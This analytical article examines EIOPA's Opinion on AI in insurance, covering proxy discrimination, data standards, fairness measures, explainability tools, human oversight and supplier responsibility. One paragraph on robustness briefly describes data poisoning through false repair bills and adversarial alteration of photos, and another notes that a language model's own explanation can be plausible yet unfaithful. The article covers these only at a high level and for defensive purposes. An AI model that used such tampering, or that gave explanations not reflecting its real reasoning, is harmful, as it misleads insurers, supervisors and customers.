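EIOPA also expects insurers to make reasonable efforts against proxy discrimination, which it explains in a footnote added after the draft. An insurer discriminates by proxy when it indirectly infers a characteristic it may not use, such as ethnicity, from one that seems legitimate, such as where a customer lives. This can happen unintentionally, because a model trained on any pattern that predicts claims can end up using postcodes as a proxy for ethnicity.

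The footnote takes its test from the Commission's guidelines on *Test-Achats*, the 2011 judgment in which the EU's Court of Justice ended different insurance premiums for men and women. An insurer should remove a proxy unless a legitimate aim objectively justifies its use and that use is appropriate and necessary. The Commission gives two examples from motor insurance:

- Insurers may charge more for a larger engine, even if men on average drive more powerful cars.
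- They may not charge by the driver's height or weight, because men are commonly taller and heavier than women.

Both variables are correlated with sex, so correlation alone cannot explain the different results, and the footnote does not give another reason. Burning Cost (2026), a blog for insurance pricing teams, suggests looking at how each variable is causally linked to risk. A powerful engine affects the risk whoever drives the car, whereas the only plausible link between body size and motor claims is through sex.

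This reading of the examples is useful, but it is one commentator's and is harder to apply to other variables, such as postcodes. A postcode can help predict claims because it reflects local traffic and car theft, but it can also reveal ethnicity. An insurer could replace the postcode with direct measures of traffic and theft, then check how much adding it back improves the predictions. If it improves them a lot, the insurer would need to find out why before keeping the postcode.

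Deleting the protected characteristic from the data does not solve the problem either, as Hu and Boumezoued note in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in insurance* (2025). It can even make the problem harder to find, because an insurer that doesn't know its customers' ethnicity cannot directly compare what different ethnic groups pay. The actuaries raised this during the consultation and said they would welcome guidance on testing for proxies or assessing fairness indirectly. EIOPA added the definition and the two examples, but no method for testing without the missing data.

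### How far does the data standard reach?

According to EIOPA, data used to train and test an AI system should be complete, accurate and appropriate. Complete data might include enough years of claims, accurate data has no material errors, and appropriate data suits the purpose. The same standards apply at every stage from collection onwards, and to data an undertaking buys from others.

The standard that data be complete, accurate and appropriate comes from Article 82 of Solvency II, which EIOPA describes as concerning data for calculating technical provisions. EIOPA applies the standard to AI systems in general. Insurance Europe read the draft's data section as covering only the activities in the section's opening paragraph, where EIOPA cites the relevant articles, and asked EIOPA to confirm this.

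Whether the cited law supports the standard depends on what the system does:

- **Reserving.** A model that estimates the eventual cost of open injury claims feeds into the technical provisions, so Article 82 fits well.
- **Motor pricing.** Article 82 does not obviously fit, but Article 260 of the Solvency II regulation requires policies on the sufficiency and quality of data for underwriting. The duty to test products also helps.
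- **Fraud detection or a customer chatbot.** Neither system calculates reserves or underwrites a policy, and testing a product is different from testing a tool that handles claims about it. None of the three articles clearly applies.

For systems like the fraud detector, EIOPA would have to rely on Article 41 of Solvency II, which sets a general duty to have effective governance. That argument is reasonable, because an insurer can hardly govern a fraud model soundly if its training data is full of errors. But this general duty does not establish that the standard for reserving data is the right one for these systems.

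EIOPA did not give Insurance Europe the confirmation it wanted. DLA Piper reports that EIOPA replied in general terms about scope, but that reply does not explain which law makes an insurer's fraud data subject to the wording of Article 82.

The expert group had also wanted data to be accurate, complete and appropriate, but it thought data governance should be based on national and European data protection law. That might suit the fraud model better, because data protection law covers personal data whether an insurer uses it for reserves or for investigations. EIOPA mentions data protection law too, but based the Opinion on the insurance legislation within its remit.

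The actuaries had complained that the draft described data quality inconsistently and did not always use the terms of Article 82. The final text uses the same three adjectives throughout, which is tidier but makes it more obvious that EIOPA borrowed them from a rule about reserves. EIOPA did not adopt the actuaries' suggestion that data need only be "reasonably" complete and accurate, although its reference to "material" errors leaves some room for small ones.

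### Five measures of fairness

Undertakings can use the fairness measures in Annex I to monitor outcomes. Four of them compare groups, such as men and women, and the last compares individuals. The right-hand column applies each measure to an invented system that decides which home insurance claims to pay at once and which to hold for review.

| Measure | What it requires | In the claims system |
|---|---|---|
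| Demographic parity | Each group receives the favourable decision at the same rate | The system pays the same share of each group's claims at once |
| Calibration | A prediction is equally reliable for each group | Of the claims it pays at once, the same share prove valid in each group; of those it holds, the same share prove invalid |
| Equalised odds | True positive and true negative rates are the same for each group | It pays valid claims at once at the same rate in each group, and holds invalid ones at the same rate |
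| Equalised opportunities | Only the rate for the favourable outcome must match | It pays valid claims at once at the same rate in each group, but may hold invalid ones at different rates |
| Individual fairness | Similar people receive similar treatment | Two similar claims get the same decision, whoever makes them |

EIOPA credits its definition of equalised odds to a 2016 paper by Hardt, Price and Srebro, but the example in the annex does not fit the definition. In the example, an insurer scans job applications, and EIOPA concludes that equalised odds would give men and women equal chances of an interview.

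Suppose 100 women and 100 men apply, and 60 of the women and 30 of the men are suitable. The system invites 80% of suitable applicants and 10% of unsuitable ones, whatever their sex, so it satisfies equalised odds. It invites 52 women (48 suitable and 4 unsuitable) but only 31 men (24 and 7). Equal chances for all applicants would be demographic parity, so an insurer that followed the example instead of the definition would wrongly test for demographic parity.

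Insurance Europe complained that the measures had no recognisable connection to insurance and suggested deleting the reference to them. The complaint is slightly overstated, since one example concerns the marketing of an insurance offer and another concerns premiums, but two are about hiring and one is about medical diagnosis. The hiring examples are particularly odd because AI hiring tools are high-risk and so fall outside the Opinion. EIOPA kept the examples in the final text.

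### Equal risk or equal price

Insurers have their own idea of fairness, called actuarial fairness, under which customers with the same risk pay the same price. It can conflict with fairness between groups.

Imagine two groups of 1,000 customers. In a year, 10% of group A and 20% of group B make a claim, and each claim costs €2,000. Ignoring expenses and profit, the premiums that match the risk are:

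Group A: 0.10 × €2,000 = €200

Group B: 0.20 × €2,000 = €400

The insurer could instead charge everyone €300. It would still collect €600,000, exactly enough to pay the claims, but each customer in group A would pay €100 more than their expected cost and each customer in group B €100 less.

If the favourable outcome is a premium of €300 or less, the single price satisfies demographic parity. The risk-based prices fail it completely, because everyone in group A gets the favourable outcome and nobody in group B does. The risk-based prices are calibrated, but the single price is not, because it treats everyone as having a 15% chance of claiming, which is too high for group A and too low for group B. An insurer cannot satisfy both measures here, because accurate predictions for each group have to differ on average.

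The single price may also be hard to sustain. If a competitor charges group A €200 and half the group switches, the first insurer collects €450,000 from its remaining 1,500 customers but pays €500,000 in claims. A law that bans all insurers from pricing by group reduces this problem, because no competitor can openly offer group A a lower price.

Even then, the gap can return through a permitted variable. Suppose drivers with powerful engines have a 25% chance of claiming and other drivers have 5%, whichever group they belong to. If a quarter of group A and three quarters of group B have powerful engines, the claim rates are again 10% and 20%. An insurer that prices only by engine would charge €500 for a powerful engine and €100 for any other, so premiums would still average €200 for group A and €400 for group B. People with the same engine pay the same price, so the insurer satisfies actuarial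 fairness but not demographic parity. The Commission's example suggests that this pricing is lawful.

EIOPA added a warning to the final text that some of the group measures could contradict actuarial fairness and that undertakings should treat them "with caution". The Actuarial Association of Europe welcomed the warning in October 2025, and said that letting undertakings choose measures that suit each use and document the trade-offs was proportionate and realistic.

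Before EIOPA published the final text, the association asked it to say which definition of fairness it expected undertakings to apply, so that results would be comparable between companies. EIOPA left the choice to the undertakings. That is sensible for uses as different as pricing and fraud detection, but it lets an insurer pick a measure that its model already passes. A supervisor would learn more by asking which measures the insurer rejected and why.

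Actuarial fairness does not determine what society should accept, either. *Artificial Intelligence Governance Principles* (2021), a consultancy's briefing with the same title as the expert group's report, notes that a higher premium can reflect a group's risk and still seem unfair if the group's members are vulnerable and struggle to get cover. If group B in the example were people on low incomes who needed a car for work, €400 might accurately reflect their risk but be more than they could afford.

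### Records and the Annex I list

EIOPA expects insurers to keep records of data and modelling methods that make a system reproducible and traceable. An insurer should be able to rebuild a model and get the same result, and to trace a result back to the data and choices behind it. For example, if a customer disputes a premium from last March, the insurer needs to know which version of the model produced it.

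Commain saw nothing new in record keeping for AI. He argued that insurers already have to document their business and how they approve products, so when they use AI for that work, the records should cover the AI too. His argument is strongest for a pricing model, which is part of a product, and weaker for software that has little to do with products.

The actuaries worried more about whether reproduction was possible. Some systems involve chance, so two training runs on the same data can produce different models. The actuaries asked whether EIOPA expected undertakings to achieve reproducibility or only to make a reasonable effort. EIOPA did not answer directly, but it changed the wording from records that "ensure" reproducibility to records that "enable" it. This suggests that undertakings must keep what someone would need to attempt reproduction, but need not guarantee an identical result.

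Annex I lists eleven types of record. Some cover the system's purpose, the staff who built it and how it fits into the company's IT. Others cover how the company collected, prepared and later improved the data, including what it did about bias. The company would also keep the code and the impact assessment, and record why it chose one type of algorithm over others, how well the model performs and how it resists attack.

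EIOPA changed "should be kept" to "could be kept" and replaced "high-risk" with "higher risk" in its description of the list. The actuaries had pointed out that the Opinion excludes high-risk uses.

The change from "should" to "could" is smaller than it looks. An undertaking can ignore the list in Annex I, but under the main text it still "should keep appropriate records", and a supervisor will probably start with the list when judging what is appropriate. Some entries also still use "should", including the most demanding one, on code and data.

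Under that entry, a company records the code of every AI model it puts into use. For high-impact systems it should also store the training data, the settings that control training, and the random seeds, which are the numbers from which a computer generates sequences of apparently random choices. The same seed gives the same sequence, so another team with the data, code, settings and seeds has a good chance of rebuilding the model.

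If this proves too burdensome, the company may use other measures that keep the model auditable and the company accountable. This fallback was already in the draft. It sets a lower standard than reproducibility, because an auditor can examine a model without being able to rebuild it. The annex suggests no alternatives, but an insurer might keep the finished model, the test results, and a description of the training data and of how it chose that data. It could then run a disputed case through the old model again, but it could not retrain the model to see whether different data would have changed the answer.

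The actuaries had warned that continuously storing large datasets has a high environmental impact, and had asked for requirements that reflect the function and sensitivity of each system. In their October 2025 note they still asked for "reasonable expectations around reproducibility and long-term data storage". EIOPA does not say how long undertakings should keep the records, or how heavy the burden must be before they can use the fallback.

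## Explainability, human oversight, robustness and outside suppliers

With good records, an insurer can trace a refused claim to a particular version of a model, but it may still be unable to explain the refusal. EIOPA therefore expects insurers to make sure that the outcomes of their AI systems "can be meaningfully explained". If a system is too complex for that, EIOPA expects them to rely more on good data, testing and human oversight.

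### Who gets which explanation

EIOPA describes the explanations that different people should receive, but it does not define "meaningfully", although the Actuarial Association of Europe had warned that readers could interpret the word in different ways.

Supervisors and auditors should be able to get a "global and comprehensive explanation" of how the system works. For a motor pricing model, that would presumably cover the data, the characteristics that affect premiums most, how they interact, and where the model performs badly.

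Customers get a much less detailed explanation. If they ask, the insurer should explain in plain language how the AI system influenced a decision that materially affects them. In the final text, EIOPA added that insurers should, where relevant, tell brokers and other intermediaries when a decision is based on an AI system. A broker can then at least tell a client who asks about a very high quote that an AI system was involved.

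Explaining a model's "influence" could require less than giving the reasons for a decision. An insurer might tell a customer that a model set the premium and that no employee changed it, without explaining the price. Because EIOPA wants customers to be able to make informed decisions, a supervisor could reasonably expect the insurer to disclose the main factors as well, but the Opinion does not make clear whether this is required.

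Commain wanted insurers to aim to explain how they govern AI, how each model works and how it reached a particular decision. He thought it unrealistic to expect every employee to explain all this. Someone who answers the phone should know the company's policy on AI, which colleague can explain a decision, and how the customer can complain.

The simplest way to meet the expectation is to use a model that people can understand, such as a GLM. EIOPA also suggests using a complex model only to challenge and fine-tune a traditional one. For example, a machine-learning model might show that young drivers with powerful cars claim more often than the insurer's GLM predicts. The actuaries could add that combination to the GLM and keep using the GLM to set prices.

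### What LIME and SHAP can explain

EIOPA mentions two tools, LIME and SHAP, for explaining models that nobody can interpret directly. Both work on any type of model because they use only its inputs and outputs.

To explain one customer's quote, LIME creates many slightly altered copies of the customer's data and runs the model on each. It then fits a simple model to the results, giving more weight to the copies that are most like the real customer. The simple model's coefficients show which characteristics most affect the quotes for customers similar to this one.

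SHAP divides the difference between a customer's quote and the average quote among the customer's characteristics. Suppose the average is €400 and a young city driver gets a quote of €700. If the tool uses only the driver's age and averages over possible locations, the model's quote is €550. If it uses only the location and averages over ages, the quote is €450. Age therefore adds €150 if the tool considers it first and €250 if it considers it second, and SHAP takes the average:

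Age: (€150 + €250) / 2 = €200

City: (€50 + €150) / 2 = €100

The two amounts add up to the €300 difference. With dozens of characteristics, there are too many orders to try, so the software usually has to estimate the result or use a shortcut.

This explanation is local, meaning it applies to one driver. If half of all drivers live in cities, the explanation for a young driver in the countryside would attribute only €100 to age, even though the model is the same. An insurer can average the results over thousands of customers to see which characteristics matter most overall, which is a useful part of a global explanation. But an average can hide what happens to a small group, and it leaves out the training data, the model's purpose and its known failures. It also does not show whether the €100 for living in a city reflects traffic or city residence acting as a proxy for ethnicity.

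EIOPA named LIME and SHAP in the main text of its draft. The actuaries feared that this would look like an endorsement and asked for a general reference to local and global tools, with examples only in a footnote. EIOPA made this change, though both of its examples are local tools. Undertakings that use such tools should document and address their assumptions and limitations.

EIOPA also accepted the actuaries' point that some AI systems need statistical explanations, provided the insurer justifies and documents them. For instance, an insurer might explain that 90% of a model's repair estimates for similar cars came within €200 of the final bill. This helps someone decide how far to trust an estimate but does not explain how the model reached it.

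### Does the IDD require an explanation?

For explanations to customers, EIOPA mainly cites Article 20(1) of the IDD, which requires undertakings to give customers objective, comprehensible information about the insurance product so that they can make an informed decision. In the final text, EIOPA added that any contract an undertaking proposes must fit the customer's demands and needs.

Article 20 gives good support for explaining a tool that recommends policies, because customers can hardly judge a recommendation without knowing what it was based on. It gives weaker support for explaining a price, because customers need to know the premium and the cover to choose between policies, but not how each insurer calculated the premium.

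Article 20 is even harder to apply to a refused claim, since the customer bought the product long ago. The duty to treat customers fairly, which EIOPA cites elsewhere in the Opinion, seems a more natural basis. The global explanation for supervisors has better support in the Solvency II regulation, which requires insurers to have information systems that produce clear and reliable information about their business and risks.

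As with the data section, Insurance Europe wanted EIOPA to limit these expectations to the scope of the laws it cites, but EIOPA again left that limit out of the final text.

### When a model is too complex to explain

EIOPA accepts that nobody can fully explain some systems, particularly those that process images, video or text. Undertakings may compensate with measures such as stronger data governance, guardrails and more human oversight. The draft allowed this whenever a system was too complex to explain fully. The final text also requires that there be no suitable alternative.

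The condition is an improvement, but EIOPA does not explain what makes an alternative suitable. Suppose a complex fraud-detection model finds 80 of every 100 fraudulent claims and an explainable one finds 78. An insurer would struggle to justify the complex model if it also delayed many honest claims and nobody could explain why. If the explainable model found only 40, the case for the complex one would be much stronger. The actuaries reported that their members would favour a clearer position from EIOPA, possibly one that restricts unexplainable models in high-impact uses.

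The compensating measures also leave customers without an explanation. Better data makes errors less likely, testing shows how common they are, and human reviewers can correct some of them, but a customer who loses money through one of the remaining errors still doesn't know what to challenge.

### An image model for car damage

An insurer might have customers photograph their cars after an accident, use a model to estimate the repair cost from the photos, and automatically pay claims estimated below €2,000. EIOPA mentions image checks as a way to pay claims faster. But the actuaries warned that the draft's passage on images could make such systems sound inherently low-risk, although they can have significant effects in claims handling.

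The insurer first considers alternatives. A simple formula based on the car's age and model would not account for the damage, and sending an assessor to every car would take days. Suppose the insurer reasonably concludes that neither is suitable.

The insurer then checks its data. The training photos need to cover different cars, colours and lighting, and it should match them to final garage bills instead of earlier estimates, which may have been wrong.

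Next, it tests the model on 1,000 closed claims that it kept out of the training data. The model's estimates average €50 too high for the 900 petrol and diesel cars. For the 100 electric cars they average €600 too low, because photos do not show battery damage. These errors mostly cancel out, so the average across all claims is only €15 too low. EIOPA expects comprehensive testing of high-impact uses before and after release, and a test that reported only the overall average would miss the large error for electric cars.

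The insurer now sends every electric car and any estimate above €2,000 to a human assessor. It also has assessors check a random sample of the automatic payments. Commain similarly proposed that where insurers cannot explain a model's output, they should still be able to have a person process the same data and compare the results. The comparison will be more informative if the assessor does not see the model's figure first.

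The insurer can still offer a partial explanation. A version of LIME for images hides patches of a photo to see which ones affect the estimate. It is reassuring if the bumper matters most, but something has gone wrong if the wall behind the car does. The insurer could tell the customer that software estimated €1,400 from the photos, mainly for the bumper, and that an assessor will look at any higher quote from a garage.

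### Language models and fraud detection

Insurance Europe argued that large language models often cannot be explained in simple terms, and that a strict explainability requirement could make it harder for insurers to use generative AI. EIOPA's exception meets much of this concern because it covers systems that process text. The exception helps most with internal tools, such as one that drafts letters for an employee to check. If an insurer let a language model decide claims, a supervisor could ask whether a system that is easier to explain would be adequate. An explanation generated by the model would not solve the problem, because it can be plausible without matching how the model reached its answer.

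The federation also wanted insurers to be able to withhold details of fraud detection from some audiences, because fraudsters could use them to avoid being caught. It accepted that auditors might still need an explanation of safety and performance, and that rejected claimants might need one about fairness. It recommended 2020 guidance from the UK's data protection regulator and the Alan Turing Institute as a model for matching explanations to their context.

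EIOPA did not add an exception for fraud, but its distinction between recipients of explanations leaves room for insurers to tell claimants less than they tell supervisors. An insurer could tell a claimant that a system selected the claim for investigation, and that an investigator then found a repair invoice dated before the accident. It need not reveal which patterns trigger an investigation. The supervisor should still get the full account, since honest claimants cannot easily challenge a rule they know nothing about.

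### Who oversees an AI system

EIOPA's section on human oversight is mostly about internal control. The laws it cites require insurers to have effective internal controls, policies on audit and outsourcing, and continuous monitoring of their products. EIOPA expects undertakings to document roles and procedures for escalating problems, and it assigns the main roles as follows.

| Who | Role |
|---|---|
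| Board | Takes responsibility for the overall use of AI, understands its uses and risks well enough, and sets and communicates the company's policy |
| Compliance and audit functions | Verify that the company's use of AI complies with the law |
| Data protection officer | Verifies that AI systems process personal data lawfully |
| Actuarial function | Controls AI systems within its own work, such as calculating technical provisions |
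| AI officer (optional) | Oversees and advises all the other functions |

In the draft, compliance, audit and the data protection officer were to "ensure" that the company followed the law. The final text changes this to "verify", which suits their role better because an auditor, for example, can check a claims model but does not run the claims department.

Insurance Europe wanted executive managers, not the board, to define and communicate the policy on AI, arguing that the board generally has an oversight function. EIOPA left the duty with the board. Its term for the board is "administrative, management or supervisory body", which is broad because company law varies between member states. In countries with a separate management board, the term may already cover the executives who sit on it, so the objection matters more where a single board consists largely of non-executives. Even there,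 executives could draft the policy for the board to adopt.

Commain supported EIOPA on this, arguing that liability gives board members a reason to spend time on AI. He did not think they needed to know every detail of every system. The actuaries wanted boards to show how they were acquiring the necessary skills, but EIOPA asks only for "sufficient knowledge".

Smaller companies may lack the people for all these roles. Commain asked EIOPA to set expectations for companies that outsource the roles, and the final text allows companies to outsource some oversight functions but they remain responsible for them. EIOPA did not answer the actuaries' question about whether one person could both run an AI function and be the data protection officer. Combining the jobs would save money, but that person might have to check their own advice.

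The actuaries also wanted the actuarial function to help with policies on model governance, but EIOPA did not add this role. AAE (2025) later argued that actuaries are well equipped to help insurers manage AI because they already work under professional standards and disciplinary oversight. The association has an interest in making this argument, though few other professions that build insurance models have comparable rules.

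### Must a person review each decision?

The Opinion does not specify when a person must review an individual decision. Commenting on the draft, the actuaries welcomed what they took to be a "human-in-the-loop" principle, a phrase that usually means a person takes part in each decision. Insurance Europe instead asked EIOPA to acknowledge that a "human on the loop", who supervises the system as a whole, is enough. Insurance Europe would allow automated oversight of low-risk systems and reserve human intervention for material decisions or anomalies.

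EIOPA used neither phrase in the final text. It kept the paragraphs general and added escalation procedures and training that fits each person's role. An insurer can therefore argue that overseeing the system is enough, but its supervisor may disagree, especially if the system is hard to explain, because EIOPA expects "increased human oversight" in such cases.

Reviewing every decision can be less useful than it sounds. An employee who must approve 400 claims in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, and will probably accept most of the model's suggestions. Someone who monitors the whole system may notice that refusals doubled after an update, but this won't help a customer whose claim the model wrongly refused on an ordinary day. The federation's rule that people handle material decisions and anomalies seems a sensible compromise, and EIOPA could have adopted it without requiring a person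 in every case.

The General Data Protection Regulation fills part of the gap. It restricts solely automated decisions that significantly affect a person, and often gives that person a right to human intervention. Here EIOPA does not build on that right.

### Accuracy, drift and attacks

EIOPA expects undertakings to define how accurate, robust and secure each system should be, and to measure its performance. Accuracy alone can mislead. If 100 of 10,000 claims are fraudulent, a model that never flags any is 99% accurate but finds no fraud. A model that flags 300 claims, 80 of them fraudulent, is 97.6% accurate, but its recall, the share of fraudulent claims it finds, is 80%. It also delays 220 honest claims, so an insurer should look at more than recall.

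Insurance Europe argued that traditional accuracy measures do not work for generative AI, because the same question can produce different answers. This is true of open-ended tasks such as writing a letter, but less convincing for factual questions. An insurer could ask a chatbot 200 questions about its policies five times each, and have employees count how many of the 1,000 answers are correct. Insurance Europe also wanted EIOPA to add "where appropriate" to the expectation on measures in general. EIOPA added it only for fairness measures, which was closer to what the actuaries had requested.

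The actuaries had also asked for more on monitoring after launch, and EIOPA's final text refers to model drift, in which a model becomes less reliable as the world changes. If garages raise their prices by 10%, a repair that the car damage model still estimates at €1,400 will cost €1,540. An insurer that compared estimates with bills every month would notice the problem fairly quickly.

Another addition concerns connections between AI systems. For example, an update might make the damage model include VAT in the estimates it passes to a fraud model trained on figures without VAT. The fraud model may then start to flag ordinary claims as inflated, even though each model passes its own tests.

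Systems should also resist tampering. In data poisoning, an attacker corrupts the data a model learns from, perhaps by submitting false repair bills that later enter the training set. In an adversarial attack, someone alters an input, such as a photo, to make a trained model give the wrong answer. The actuaries also raised the related problem of synthetic content in fraudulent claims, which EIOPA does not discuss. For example, a convincing fake photo of a dented door could deceive a model that works as intended.

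If a system fails anyway, the insurer needs a fallback plan. EIOPA has a clear legal basis for this in DORA, which requires tested plans. A test might show that the plan is unrealistic. For example, if the damage model handles 600 claims a day and the insurer's eight assessors can each handle 20, they could process only 160. The insurer would then need outside help or a rule about which customers to serve first.

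### Systems from outside suppliers

According to EIOPA's cost-benefit assessment, insurers develop most of their AI systems themselves, but a high proportion also buy components or work with outside companies. The draft dealt with suppliers only in passing. In the final text, EIOPA added paragraph 3.11, which makes undertakings "ultimately responsible" for the AI systems they use, whoever developed them.

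Commain had insisted that insurers should not escape liability by outsourcing software development, since customers don't care who wrote the software. He based the insurer's liability on Article 49 of Solvency II, which concerns outsourcing. The Opinion does not cite that article, perhaps because buying software is not always outsourcing.

Insurers often cannot see a supplier's code or training data, so Insurance Europe wanted EIOPA to exempt bought-in systems from the expectation to keep records of both. It argued that taking reasonable steps to get information should be enough, because suppliers have a legal duty to share documentation about their products. But the AI Act's main documentation duties apply to high-risk systems and general-purpose models, so the seller of a specialised tool for motor claims may have no such duty.

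EIOPA did not grant the exemption. Undertakings should obtain adequate information and assurances about a system's capabilities, limitations, and training and testing data. If a supplier's intellectual property rights make some controls difficult, undertakings should reduce the risk in other ways, such as contract clauses, external audits, or their own testing and monitoring. DLA Piper reports that respondents named generative AI as an example of a tool whose data and explanations insurers find hard to control.

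Suppose the insurer in the car damage example had bought its model, and the supplier refused to reveal the training photos. The insurer could still test the model on its 1,000 closed claims and discover the problem with electric cars. It could not retrain the model, but it could send those cars to assessors. It might also require the supplier by contract to allow an independent audit of the system and to give notice of every update, so that the insurer can repeat its tests.

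A large insurer may be able to negotiate those terms, but a small broker using a chatbot from a global technology company probably has to accept the standard contract. The broker can test the chatbot and limit what it does, but if the results are poor, its only option may be not to use it. EIOPA does not explain how much information is "adequate" when the supplier has all the bargaining power.

Testing by individual insurers will not remove concentration risk, which EIOPA warned of in the cost-benefit assessment because relatively few companies provide the underlying technology. If many insurers use the same damage model, a faulty update could affect all of them at once, and their fallback plans might depend on the same few firms of assessors. EIOPA did not include its warning in the Opinion.
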